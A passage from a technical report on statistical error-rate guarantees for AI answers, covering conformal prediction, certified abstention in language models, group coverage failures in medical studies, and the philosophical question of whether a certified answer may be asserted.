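In conformal prediction, the 5% chance of error is over the random draw of both the calibration cases and the new question. Once the developers have their 999 cases, the threshold is fixed, and its true coverage may be slightly above or below 95%, usually between about 93.5% and 96.5% if the cases are independent. Shafer and Vovk (2008), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, stress that the 95% belongs to the method, not to the set it produces from particular data. In their example with two possible labels, some sets contain both and are certain to be right, and others are empty and certain to be wrong, which is compatible with 95% coverage.

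A binomial certificate contains two percentages. The 95% means that if a threshold's risk is above 1%, at most 5% of calibration samples would lead the developers to certify it. The 1% is the certified limit on risk for the questions the system will go on to answer.

Conformal abstention instead limits the probability that the system answers a question and gets it wrong. Abstentions don't count as errors. The rank argument proves this guarantee too. Each wrong answer in the calibration sample gets its confidence as a score, and each correct answer gets a score of zero. With 999 cases, the system answers only when its confidence is above the 950th smallest score. It can then give a wrong answer to a new question only if that answer's score is above the same value, which has a probability of at most 5%.

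*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that this probability differs from the error rate among the answers users see. If a system answers 20% of questions, and 5% of all questions get wrong answers, a quarter of its answers are wrong.

| Guarantee | What it limits | What is random |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal set at 5% | The chance that the set omits the true answer | The calibration cases and the new question |
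| Conformal abstention at 5% | The chance that a question leads to a wrong answer, with abstentions counted as harmless | The calibration cases and the new question |
| Binomial certificate of 1% at 95% confidence | The error rate among answers | The calibration sample for the 95%, future answered questions for the 1% |

Only the binomial certificate directly supports the opening example's claim that at most 1% of the system's answers are wrong. All three guarantees are averages over a population of questions, and they assume that new questions resemble the old ones and that the developers marked the old ones correctly.

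### The minimum abstention rate

A threshold can make an inaccurate system reliable only by making it abstain. Let *b* be the base error (the error rate if the system answers everything), α the target selective risk, and *r* the answer rate.

Every error in the base rate belongs either to a question that the system answers or to one that it declines. Errors of the first sort make up at most α*r* of all questions, because the system meets its target. The others make up at most 1 − *r*, even if every answer it withholds would have been wrong. So *b* ≤ α*r* + (1 − *r*), which gives *r* ≤ (1 − *b*)/(1 − α). The abstention rate, 1 − *r*, is therefore at least

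(*b* − α)/(1 − α).

With a base error of 30% and a target of 5%, the system must decline at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of questions. If it answered 1,000 questions, it would get 700 right and 300 wrong. Even if it could tell perfectly which were which, it could give all 700 correct answers and only 36 wrong ones without exceeding its target, so it would have to decline the other 264.

Real confidence scores are far from perfect. The Qwen model got 43.9% of the English medical questions wrong when it answered all of them, and it had to decline 80% of them to lower its error rate to 9.8%. With a perfect confidence score, it would have reached the same error rate by declining about 38%. Most of the lost answers were due to the model ranking its own answers poorly, not to its lack of medical knowledge.

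Kotte recommends calculating the minimum before trying to certify anything, and calculated it for six openly available models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. At a 10% target, the average minimum for five of them was 38% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 78% on Natural Questions, a harder set. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, including tasks such as extracting names from text. At strict targets, Kotte could certify only 51 to 80 combinations, depending on the bound. Even at a looser target of 40%, only 13% of the question-answering combinations could be certified.

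A more accurate model would have a lower minimum, and one whose base error is already below the target would not need to abstain. But proving that its error is below the target would still require enough calibration questions.

### Adapting the methods to language models

Conformal prediction suits multiple-choice questions, where a program can score every option. It is harder to apply to open questions, because nobody can list all the possible answers and a language model can phrase the same answer in many ways. Researchers responded in 2024 with two methods that start from what the model has written.

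Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto's conformal factuality method splits a draft into separate claims, gives each a confidence score and deletes those below a calibrated threshold, so that the remaining claims are all factual with a chosen probability. For example, it might shorten "The bridge opened in 1931 and crosses a river" to "The bridge crosses a river." Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, notes that the guarantee does not ensure that the remaining text is informative.

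The other method is conformal abstention, from Yasin Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues. Their system samples several responses to a question and abstains if they are too dissimilar. Its guarantee limits the chance that a question leads to a wrong answer.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, argue that this is the wrong quantity to control. Anyone can see whether the system has answered, so what matters is the probability that an answer is correct once it has been given. They obtain a formula for this from Bayes' rule:

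P(correct given answered) = P(answered given correct) × P(correct) / P(answered).

For example, suppose half of a model's answers are correct. If the system gives 80% of the correct answers and answers 50% of all questions, then 0.8 × 0.5/0.5, or 80%, of the answers it gives are correct. Xu and colleagues use conformal arguments to bound the answer rate and the share of correct answers that the system keeps. But they treat the share of correct answers in the calibration sample as the exact overall probability of a correct answer. Because that share is an estimate and the formula doesn't allow for its error, the formula doesn't provide the finite-sample guarantee they claim.

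Xu and colleagues also propose a better confidence score. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adjusts a list of numbers that represents the text. Xu and colleagues examine the parts of each layer that store facts. They measure how much these parts contribute to the list, how far they change its direction, and whether the result resembles the results for questions the model answered correctly. They use these measurements to correct a score based on word probabilities. On Natural Questions, the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than an incorrect one rose from 0.68 to 0.83 for a small Gemma model. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, it rose only from 0.71 to 0.72.

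Xu and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on six datasets. At answer rates from 10% to 90%, their method did better than the alternatives, and an average of 75% of the answers given were correct. This figure is a measured average and isn't guaranteed.

### Answer rates at different targets

Dong and Shinnou's method, confidence-interval calibration, puts an explicit target on selective risk. They tested seven models on CommonsenseQA and TriviaQA at targets from 5% to 25%, using semantic entropy from ten sampled responses. They repeatedly split each dataset into a calibration half and a test half, 100 times in all. On TriviaQA, the Clopper–Pearson version gave these results:

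| Model | Base error | Answer rate at 5% target | Splits with no passing threshold at 5% | Answer rate at 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 23.8% | 34 | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.5% | 39.0% | 4 | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 62.1% | 0 | 99.9% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 11.8% | 67.0% | 0 | 92.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.5% | 71.6% | 0 | 93.7% |
| Vicuna-7B | 16.9% | 29.9% | 99 | 56.7% |
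| Vicuna-13B | 11.6% | 56.7% | 0 | 89.1% |

At targets of 20% and 25%, every model answered every question because its base error was already below the target. At 5%, Qwen2.5-3B could in principle have answered 88% of the questions, but it answered 24% in the splits where any threshold passed. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold ever passed at 5% for six of the seven models.

Accuracy alone does not determine the answer rate. Qwen2.5-14B had the lowest base error, but OpenChat-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B answered more questions at the 5% target, presumably because semantic entropy better separated their right answers from their wrong ones.

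When the Clopper–Pearson version found a threshold, the average error on the test half was almost always below the target. The two exceptions, both at the 5% target, were the smaller Vicuna model on TriviaQA, with an average error of 5.7% and a passing threshold in only 1 of the 100 splits, and the larger Vicuna model on CommonsenseQA, with an average error of 5.5% and a passing threshold in 14. When passing is this rare, the samples that pass are likely to be unusually lucky, so these errors may be another sign that searching for a threshold needs a correction.

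The TriviaQA figures also depend on a generous marking scheme that counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6. Marking can greatly change the measured risk. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, found that risks certified at 10% for writing database queries were 17% and 20% when experts judged the answers.

### Separate budgets for wrong answers and unanswerable questions

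Some questions have no right answer because they rest on a false premise, as when a user asks why a bridge closed in 1950 when it never closed. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, argues that one confidence score cannot handle both false-premise questions and ordinary mistakes, because models often answer false-premise questions as fluently as sound ones.

Wagner's system therefore answers only if two scores are both high enough. One is the usual confidence in the answer. The other estimates whether the question is answerable, using a simple classifier trained on the model's internal states. On SelfAware, a mix of ordinary and unanswerable questions, this classifier ranked an answerable question above an unanswerable one 97% to 99% of the time. Much of that success was due to differences in wording, since a classifier given only the words of the question did so 87% of the time.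 On real questions from Reddit, some of which had false premises, the classifier based on internal states scored 69% to 73% on the same measure, while scores based on ordinary confidence were close to chance.

The system is allowed to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of the wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner chose the two thresholds on one sample, tested them on a second with Clopper–Pearson bounds at 90% joint confidence, and measured performance on a third. This avoids the problem with searching that affects Dong and Shinnou's experiments.

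The two-score system met both budgets for two of the five models. With Llama-3.1-8B, it gave 75% of the correct answers, compared with 31% for a system that used only confidence. With Qwen2.5-14B, it gave 47%. The test sets contained only 16 and 17 correct answers, respectively, so the 75% represents 12 answers. When Wagner repeated the process on 100 random splits per model, the system was certified in 68 splits with Llama-3.1-8B and in 18 with Gemma 2 2B, the smallest model. When certified, it seldom exceeded either budget on the test questions. Combining the scores into a single number sometimes preserved more correct answers, but made it impossible to tell which kind of failure had used up the allowance.

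The 50% budget limits the share of wrong answers that the system lets through, but it is easy to misread as an error rate among the answers given. Llama-3.1-8B answered 42% of the answerable questions correctly, so out of 1,000 such questions it would get 420 right and 580 wrong. If the system gave 75% of the correct answers and 50% of the wrong ones, it would give 315 correct answers and 290 wrong ones. The budget would therefore permit a selective risk of about 48%, even before counting unanswerable questions. The actual risk could be much lower, but the certificate would not establish that.

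### Learning from feedback during use

All of these methods need a calibration sample with known answers. A deployed system may get only a thumbs-up or thumbs-down for the answers it gives, and its users' questions may change over time. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) instead adjusts the threshold after each question. A thumbs-down on an answer shows that every threshold low enough to let that answer through would have led to the same error, so one piece of feedback can update many thresholds at once.

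Their guarantee bounds the error rate among all the answers in a long stream. This rate may exceed the target by an amount that shrinks as the stream gets longer. The guarantee doesn't assume exchangeability and holds even if an opponent picks the questions in response to the system's past behaviour. The randomness comes from the algorithm's own choice of thresholds.

In a simulated conversation of 15,000 questions with a target error rate of 10%, the error rate among GPT-5.4's answers fell to about 11%, compared with about 19% when it never abstained. However, with 1,000 candidate thresholds and 95% confidence, the proven bound allows the error rate to exceed the target by about 11 percentage points after 15,000 questions, even if the system answers all of them. An error rate of about 21% would therefore have been consistent with the guarantee, although it is higher than the rate without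 any abstention.

### How far these rates are from lottery odds

Ana has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong about her ticket. A system that just meets a 25% error target is wrong 250,000 times as often, and a 1% risk of error is still 10,000 times hers. The targets in these studies are closer to the 20% chance that a red bus hit Mrs Brown.

To certify lottery odds by the same method, such as a selective risk of at most one in a million at 95% confidence, developers would need about three million independent calibration answers with no mistakes. They would also have to grade every answer accurately.

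Most current certificates therefore don't guarantee the low error rate that makes the lottery case puzzling. Nobody can object that Ben's remark about Ana's ticket was likely to be false. But if a system's only certificate allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong, the risk of error may be enough to rule out answering "1931" without qualification.

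## What a guaranteed error rate implies for a single answer

If the developers' certificate is sound, the answer "1931" is at least 99% likely to be right when the user treats it as a random draw from all the system's answers. But the user also knows that the question is about a bridge and asks for a year, and the system may make far more mistakes on such questions.

Ana does not have this problem because every ticket in a fair lottery has the same chance of winning. Her odds are the same whether she thinks of her ticket as one of the million, one sold on a Tuesday or one ending in 7. The certificate has no such symmetry. It is a marginal guarantee, which holds on average over all cases. A conditional guarantee would hold within a specified group of cases or, ideally, for each input.

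In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain the difference between marginal and conditional coverage with the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. If the ranges have 95% marginal coverage, they are right for 95% of patients overall, but they could be wrong for every patient under 25 as long as they are right often enough for older ones. With 95% conditional coverage, each patient's range would have a 95% chance of being right, whatever the patient's age, family history and symptoms.

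### How low coverage can fall within a group

Let *a* be the permitted error rate, *g* the group's share of all cases and *c* the coverage within the group. Coverage outside the group cannot exceed 1, so overall coverage is at most *gc* + (1 − *g*). The guarantee makes it at least 1 − *a*. Therefore 1 − *a* ≤ *gc* + 1 − *g*, which gives

*c* ≥ 1 − *a*/*g*.

If *g* is no larger than *a*, the right-hand side is zero or negative, and the guarantee implies nothing about the group. Akhtar and Tanveer (2026) prove this bound in *SAGE-CP* and show that coverage can fall that low.

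With a 5% error target and a group that makes up 10% of cases, coverage in the group can be as low as 1 − 0.05/0.10, or 50%. Out of 1,000 questions, the system may get 50 wrong, and all 50 could be among the group's 100. If the group had only 50 questions, the system could get every one of them wrong. The same reasoning applies to selective risk if *g* is the group's share of the answered questions. If questions about bridges make up 2% of those the certified system answers, half of its answers about bridges could be wrong.

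Akhtar and Tanveer also measured how uneven coverage was in an image classifier built from four models. The classifier stopped after the first model if that model was confident enough and otherwise ran more of them. With a single threshold and a 90% target, coverage across ten datasets averaged 90.0%. But on the worse of the two routes it averaged 62.3%, and on three of the datasets it was about 30% to 37%.

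### Why no useful method can guarantee every input

No useful method can avoid this problem by guaranteeing 95% coverage for every input. This follows from a theorem due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman, which Barber and colleagues restate. Suppose a method predicts a range for some number, and its coverage is at least 1 − α at almost every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then the expected length of its range is infinite at almost every input, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly. With such a method, the doctor could not give patients a useful limit on how much their blood pressure might change.

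The informal reason is that past cases provide little information about a new one unless similar cases have similar outcomes. If the doctor's measurements are fine enough, no past patient matches the new one exactly. Even if patients very like her all responded well to the drug, how patients respond might change abruptly at exactly her combination of symptoms, and no amount of past data could exclude that. A method that has to work for every possible distribution must allow for such a change at every combination of symptoms.

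Statisticians can avoid the theorem's limit by assuming that outcomes vary smoothly with the inputs. Coverage at each input can then approach the target as the data grow, but the guarantee depends on that assumption. *Conditional predictive inference with L<sup>k</sup>-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimates of the average or median outcome at each input. The theorem does not strictly cover questions typed in words, because text is discrete, but the difficulty is much the same. Unless the calibration sample contains the exact question many times, the developers must assume that success on similar questions carries over to it.

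A more modest aim would be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of cases, including groups that nobody has thought of. By the group bound, 99.5% coverage overall would be enough, because 0.005/0.10 is 0.05. Coverage that high usually requires very wide ranges, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do much better. To get narrower ranges, developers have to choose a limited collection of groups in advance.

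### Guarantees misread as claims about patients

Medical writers sometimes promise that conformal prediction will measure the uncertainty for an individual patient, which the theorem rules out. Jessica Hullman's *Loving, hating, and sometimes misinterpreting conformal prediction for medical decisions* discusses a commentary in *Nature Medicine* that starts from the fact that every patient is unique and recommends conformal prediction for producing "personalized measures of uncertainty". *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares this mistake to the common one of thinking that the 95% in a 95% confidence interval applies to the particular interval a study reports.

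Hullman suggests that people confuse using a patient's own data to build a set of possible diagnoses with having a guarantee for that patient. The confusion is understandable, because the set does depend on the patient. A patient with an ambiguous rash may get a set of three diagnoses while another gets only one, but the doctor would attach the same 95% to both sets.

She also criticises descriptions of the conformal score as a measure of how strange a patient is, as if it could detect a change in the patient population. The score only compares a possible diagnosis with the model's prediction. Other writers make the opposite mistake and dismiss conformal prediction because the simplest version has only a marginal guarantee, although some versions have guarantees for chosen groups.

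### Two medical examples from 2026

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, used a health survey of 442,067 American adults to predict who had ever been diagnosed with a heart attack. For each person, the conformal set could contain "yes", "no" or both. Overall coverage met the 90% target, but coverage was about 94% for women and 86% for men, and it fell from 99% for people aged 18 to 39 to 82% for those aged 60 and over, who were at the highest risk.

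For the older group, even 82% overstates how reliable a single answer was. About 59% of their sets contained both answers, and such a set cannot be wrong. All the errors therefore fell in the other 41%, where 44% of the single answers were wrong, so a doctor who looked only at definite results for older patients would have found them little better than a coin toss.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, studied forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Two models used a patient's first visit to predict brain and memory measures one, two and four years later, and gave a range for each. The ranges were meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. They did so 82.5% of the time for patients in one cohort who scored above 4 on a scale of dementia severity, and 64% of the time for those who also carried a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, though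 this last group was very small. High-risk clinical groups fell short of the target by 6.1 percentage points on average, while groups defined by age, sex, education or race were on target on average.

The paper's abstract reports that population-wide ranges fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target (84%), but the detailed results put the failure rate for these ranges at 44%. The abstract's figure therefore appears to include failures of separate group thresholds too. Even at the lower rate, the marginal guarantee often hid poor coverage for the patients most likely to need an accurate forecast.

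### Repairs and their costs

The obvious fix is group-conditional calibration, in which developers sort the calibration scores separately for each group and give each group its own threshold. The ranking proof then applies within each group.

*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) presents a method, conditional factuality control, that instead varies the threshold from question to question. A language model writes several answers, a second model scores them, and the system keeps those that pass the threshold. The aim is to keep at least one correct answer at the chosen rate. The threshold is looser for questions that look hard, for example because the second model gives all the answers low scores.

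Both repairs helped the groups with the worst coverage:

| Study | Group | Target | Coverage with one threshold | Coverage after repair | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akhtar and Tanveer | Worse route, average of ten datasets | 90% | 62.3% | 88.7% | Average set grows from 1.9 to 2.2 labels |
| Bin Tareaf and colleagues | Aged 60 and over | 90% | 82% | 90% | Sets with both answers rise from 59% to 71% |
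| Zhong and colleagues | Dementia score above 4 | 90% | 82.5% | 90% | Ranges about twice as wide |
| Ye and colleagues, school maths | Worst of five difficulty groups | 95% | 79.9% | 88.5% | Answers kept fall from 4.7 to 2.4 |
| Ye and colleagues, trivia | Worse of two groups | 75% | 56.7% | 74.6% | Answers kept rise from 1.1 to 1.3 |

Reaching the coverage target does not make single answers reliable. In the heart study, only 29% of the sets for older people contained a single answer after the repair. If 10% of all their sets were wrong, about 35% of these single answers were wrong. The repair also gave 9.5% of the youngest group an empty set, because the method had to lower their coverage from 99% to 90%. Bin Tareaf and colleagues got better results by keeping the common threshold for young people and using separate ones for everybody else.

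Small groups are also a problem, because the method now needs at least 19 calibration cases in each group to guarantee 95% coverage without returning every possible value. When a group had too few cases, Zhong and colleagues used the largest available score. With separate thresholds and a 95% target, coverage then fell to 58% for patients with two copies of the gene variant.

Zhong and colleagues' own repair pools scores from several rounds of training, which gives a typical group about 78 scores instead of 17, and keeps each group's threshold at or above the population's. The repair worked for most groups, but coverage for patients with both the gene variant and a high dementia score remained near 91% at a 95% target. Pooling also weakens the proof, which now guarantees only that the error rate is at most roughly twice the target. More data would help with rare groups, but it would not help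 a population-wide threshold cover a group whose outcomes are harder to predict, which was the other cause of failure they identified.

Ye and colleagues' results are less impressive than they look in the table. On the maths problems, coverage in the worst group was still well below the 95% target. Their theorem guarantees coverage only for averages weighted by functions of difficulty that the developers chose in advance, so it does not guarantee 95% in each of these five groups. A simple rule that kept only the top-scored answer reached 86.5% in the worst group, so most of the improvement did not require conditional control.

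The method had a clearer advantage on trivia, where the simple rule reached only 55.9%. But the result depended on the question features used to set the threshold. At a 70% target, coverage in the worse group was 49.3% with a single threshold, 45.1% with one choice of features and 62.8% with another.

Selective answering has similar drawbacks. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set separate thresholds for groups of questions and applied a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups. On a set of school science questions, this kept two of three small language models within their error limit in all 500 trials, but lowered their answer rates by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder test, one of those two models declined every question and the other still slightly exceeded the limit in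 its worst group.

Certifying many groups also takes a lot of data. To certify a 1% risk in each of 20 groups with 95% joint confidence, using a Bonferroni correction, developers would need 597 error-free answers per group, or 11,940 in all.

### The reference class problem

Someone has to choose the groups, and every question belongs to many of them. The question about the bridge is also about engineering and about the 1930s, and it is one on which the model was confident. The system may have a different error rate in each of these groups. Philosophers call the problem of choosing among them the reference class problem, because a reference class is the group whose frequency someone uses to assign a probability to an individual case.

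Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, illustrates the problem with the case of Charles Shonubi, who was caught at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. He had made seven earlier smuggling trips, and his sentence depended on the total for all eight. To estimate it, analysts used the amounts found on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport. But they could have used all smugglers at that airport, or Nigerian smugglers at any airport. Shonubi was also a toll collector on the George Washington Bridge, and using data on toll collectors would have given a very different figure.

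Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Wesley Salmon added that the class should be homogeneous, which means dividing cases by every feature known to affect the frequency and by no others. In practice these aims conflict, because each extra feature leaves fewer cases to count, and a class that contains only this question about this bridge has no other cases. The impossibility theorem reflects the same difficulty, since it concerns guarantees for classes too narrow to contain any past cases.

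*The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reviews medical models that are all valid but give the same person very different risks, and argues that there is no unique way to distribute risk among the members of a population. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) argues that the reference class problem is not really a problem, because people can choose a prediction method that is calibrated on the sets they care about. That is sensible advice for a hospital that wants accurate forecasts for older patients, but it is less helpful to a patient who belongs to several such sets and gets a different figure from each.

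### Whether deep networks find the right class

Buchholz proposes that deep neural networks can ease the problem when there are many cases with many recorded features. His argument connects the way these networks learn with each of the three requirements:

- **Narrowness.** A network can use thousands of features at once, such as every pixel of an image, and each extra feature narrows the class.
- **Reliability.** Developers train networks on very large datasets.
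- **Homogeneity.** Training rewards accuracy, so the network has to use the features that matter. It also tends to find simple solutions, which give irrelevant features little or no weight.

Large networks often predict new cases well, even though a traditional statistical model with so many variables would usually fit the noise in its sample and predict badly. Buchholz limits his claim to situations where training finds the best available fit, new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones, and the network works reliably. He notes that small changes to the input can cause errors in several kinds of network.

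One weakness is that his evidence for success, accuracy over many new cases, is itself an average. By the group bound, a network that is right 95% of the time could be right only half the time in a group that makes up 10% of cases.

Image classification is Buchholz's main example, so Akhtar and Tanveer's results are a good test. Their models had access to the whole image, but coverage still differed greatly between the two routes, so the route was a relevant feature in Salmon's sense. Buchholz could reply that the single threshold was at fault, since separate thresholds largely solved the problem without changing the models. That is a fair defence of the networks' predictions, but it means a network can use a very narrow class to make a prediction while the guarantee still applies to a much broader one.

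Language models raise a similar problem. In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) found many trivia questions on which all of a Qwen model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is zero in all these cases, so it treats the answers as equally safe, but some were wrong. A simple classifier trained on the model's internal states often gave the wrong ones a higher risk. The zero-entropy answers were therefore not a homogeneous class, because the model's internal states contained relevant information that entropy left out.

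Equally accurate models can also disagree about an individual. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes this as closely related to the reference class problem. If training reliably found the right class for each person, we would expect good models to agree much more. The paper describes a way to build models that fit the data for many reference classes at once. This improves on a single average, but somebody still has to specify the classes, and a model can fit all of them without giving the right probability for a particular person.

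Buchholz is probably right that networks often choose a useful class for prediction. But even if "1931" is a good prediction, we don't know the error rate for predictions just like it, and the developers' 1% is still the rate across all the system's answers.

### Who decides which answers are correct

A certificate also depends on how the developers marked the calibration answers. Liu and colleagues studied database queries. The usual test for these runs the system's query and a reference query on one database and marks the answer correct if the results match. But queries with different meanings can give the same result by chance. A search for employees over 60 and one for employees over 65 will match if the company has nobody aged 61 to 65.

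When Liu and colleagues replaced the single database with several, the measured risk was 2.7 to 10.2 percentage points higher than under the original marking. The stricter test also made mistakes. Experts who reviewed two models' answers judged that only 36% to 37% of the answers the test rejected were wrong, and that 15% to 18% of those it accepted were wrong too. An estimated 17.5% of the questions had faulty reference queries. These marking errors help explain why the experts' risk figures were so far above the certified 10%.

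Strictly speaking, the guarantee limits how often the marking procedure would reject an answer. If the answer key gave the year construction of the bridge began instead of the year it opened, the system could pass calibration by making the same mistake.

### When the questions change

All these guarantees, apart from those for online methods, assume that new questions resemble the calibration questions. A change in the mix of easy and hard questions is enough to break this assumption. Suppose 2% of a system's answers to easy questions are wrong, and 17% of its answers to hard ones. If 80% of the calibration answers are to easy questions, the overall error rate is 5%. If users' questions shift so that half the answers are to hard ones, the overall rate rises to 9.5%, even though the error rate for each kind of question hasn't changed.

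When Salem and colleagues shifted the mix of groups, the error rate with a single threshold exceeded its budget in up to 47% of trials. Using a separate threshold for each group protects against such a shift, because a system that stays within its budget in every group also stays within it for any mix of them. Separate thresholds do not help if questions within a group become harder. Other methods adjust for shifts by giving some calibration cases more weight, but Hullman points out that users still have to specify which changes to protect against. She thinks no method can adjust for shifts without some knowledge of what might change.

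A single user's questions can also differ from the developers' sample. An engineer who asks only about old bridges could see an error rate far above 1% for as long as she uses the system, even if the certificate holds for users as a whole. Online methods like the one Lee and colleagues tested don't assume that new questions resemble the sample, but they limit the error rate only over a long stream of answers, so someone who asks a question just after the topics change may face a much higher risk of error.

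## Whether an answer backed only by an error-rate guarantee may be asserted

Carla asks a certified system when a bridge opened, and it answers "1931". She knows that at most 1% of the system's answers are wrong, but she knows nothing about how it works. She tells a friend, "The bridge opened in 1931", and she is right. The work on lotteries suggests an argument that she should not have said it:

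1. People should assert only what they know.
2. Naked statistical evidence alone does not give anyone knowledge about a single case.
3. A guarantee about a population of answers is naked statistical evidence about each answer.
4. So someone whose only ground for an answer is such a guarantee does not know that the answer is correct.
5. So that person should not assert it.

Anyone who thinks Carla spoke properly has to reject one of the premises or deny that the guarantee is her only ground. Real systems are more accurate on some kinds of question than on others, but the argument does not depend on this.

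A limited search found no published work that makes this argument about error-rate guarantees. Vandenburgh (2023), in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, comes closest by comparing trust in an accurate model with blaming Blue Bus for an accident because it owns most of the buses. But he focuses mainly on when people may believe a model's output, and on accuracy in general. The numbered argument, the pair of systems described below and the verdicts on them are this report's own inferences from the wider literature.

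### Who makes the assertion

Premise 1 applies only to someone who can assert and know things, and philosophers dispute whether a language model can do either. Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice with norms. They think a model that has had only its initial training on text does not meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness, a form of fine-tuning, may give the model's outputs a descriptive function, but people still cannot sanction the model.

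However, people can use a system to make assertions on their behalf. If an airline's chatbot tells a customer that her ticket is refundable, the airline may have asserted it.

Models can also apply rules about assertion, whether or not they can assert anything themselves. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, asked language models what they could say in various situations. When the evidence showed that a claim was true but the speaker believed it was false, the models would say only that it was false. They were following the rule that one should say what one believes, which is less demanding than the knowledge norm. This does not show that the models have beliefs of their own.

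The argument is easiest to assess when applied to someone who clearly can know and assert things, such as Carla or the people who run the system.

### Whether a high probability could be enough

Rejecting the knowledge norm would not be enough to justify Carla's remark. Kvanvig and McKinnon reject the norm, but they still think the odds are the wrong kind of reason for saying that a ticket lost, and they could say the same about the certificate. Anyone who defends her remark by appealing only to the certificate has to hold that a high probability is sometimes enough for assertion.

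*Probabilistic Inference and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) defends something like this for AI programs. It starts from the rule that a program should accept any statement whose probability is above a critical number, which depends on the stakes. If the lottery is large enough that a particular ticket's probability of losing is above that number, the program should answer a categorical "no" when asked whether that ticket will win. But it may answer "I don't know", followed by the probability, when asked whether two particular tickets will both lose.

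By this rule, Carla may say "1931" if 99% is high enough for her purposes. But if two of the system's answers are each 99% likely to be right, the probability that both are right could be as low as 98%. If that is too low, she could assert each answer separately but would have to say "I don't know" if someone asked whether both were true.

Goodman and Salow's theory also allows some knowledge from probability alone, but what Carla can know, like what Ana can know, depends on the question. With a threshold of 0.99, Carla can rule out an error if the question is just whether "1931" is correct, but not if the question is which of the system's last 1,000 answers were wrong, when she knows that exactly ten were and any ten are equally likely.

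Premise 2 is therefore open to dispute, and Reed and Baumann also defend claims to knowledge about lottery tickets. But the premise fits what most philosophers and most survey participants say about tickets, and the theories that reject it have awkward consequences. It is less clear that the guarantee is Carla's only ground for her answer.

### Two systems with the same certificate

Suppose a country has 10,000 road bridges, of which 9,950 are open to traffic and 50 are closed. Two systems answer questions about whether a given bridge is open. Default always answers "open". Lookup reads the bridge's entry in the highway authority's register, which contains 50 mistakes: 49 open bridges appear as closed, and one closed bridge appears as open. Each system gives the wrong answer for 50 bridges, or 0.5% of the total. The developers test both on large random samples and certify that each has an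 error rate of at most 1%.

| | Default | Lookup |
|---|---|---|
| Open bridges described correctly | 9,950 of 9,950 | 9,901 of 9,950 |
| Closed bridges described correctly | 0 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| "Open" answers that are right | 9,950 of 10,000 (99.5%) | 9,901 of 9,902 (99.99%) |
| "Closed" answers that are right | None given | 49 of 98 (50%) |

Default is an extreme version of a case Vandenburgh discusses. If 2% of patients have a disease, a model that rarely detects it will usually be right, even if its output is only weakly related to who is ill.

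Carla asks about the bridge at Mill Lane, which is open. Both systems would output "open", and she would have the same certificate whichever she used. But if the bridge had been closed, Default would still have output "open" and she would have believed it. Lookup would very probably have output "closed", as it does for 49 of the 50 closed bridges. Her belief is therefore insensitive if she used Default and sensitive if she used Lookup.

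The certificate would have been just as valid if the Mill Lane bridge had been closed, so premise 3 is right about the certificate. But Carla also relies on the answer, because she would have believed that the bridge was closed if that had been the system's answer. The certificate is her evidence that the system is reliable, and the answer is her evidence about the bridge. Similarly, a thermometer may come with a certificate of accuracy, but people learn the temperature from the reading.

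Default's answer gives her no evidence beyond the certificate. Lookup is about 50 times as likely to answer "open" if the bridge is open as if it is closed. Someone who uses Lookup therefore has evidence beyond the guarantee, even if she doesn't realise it, and step 4 does not apply to her.

Sensitivity is not enough for knowledge, though. Suppose Lookup correctly answers "closed" for another bridge. If that bridge had been open, Lookup would very probably have answered "open", because it is right about 99.5% of open bridges. Carla's belief is therefore sensitive, but only half of Lookup's "closed" answers are right. Few people would say that she knows the bridge is closed, and she can't detect the problem from the 1% certificate.

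Whether Carla's belief is safe when she uses Default depends on the bridge. If inspectors almost closed the Mill Lane bridge last week, she could easily have been wrong, so her belief is unsafe. If the bridge is new and sound, it could not easily have been closed, so her belief is safe even though Default involves no check of the bridge. Counting the method's errors about other bridges would make Default unsafe, but it would also count against Lookup, which wrongly classifies one closed bridge as open.

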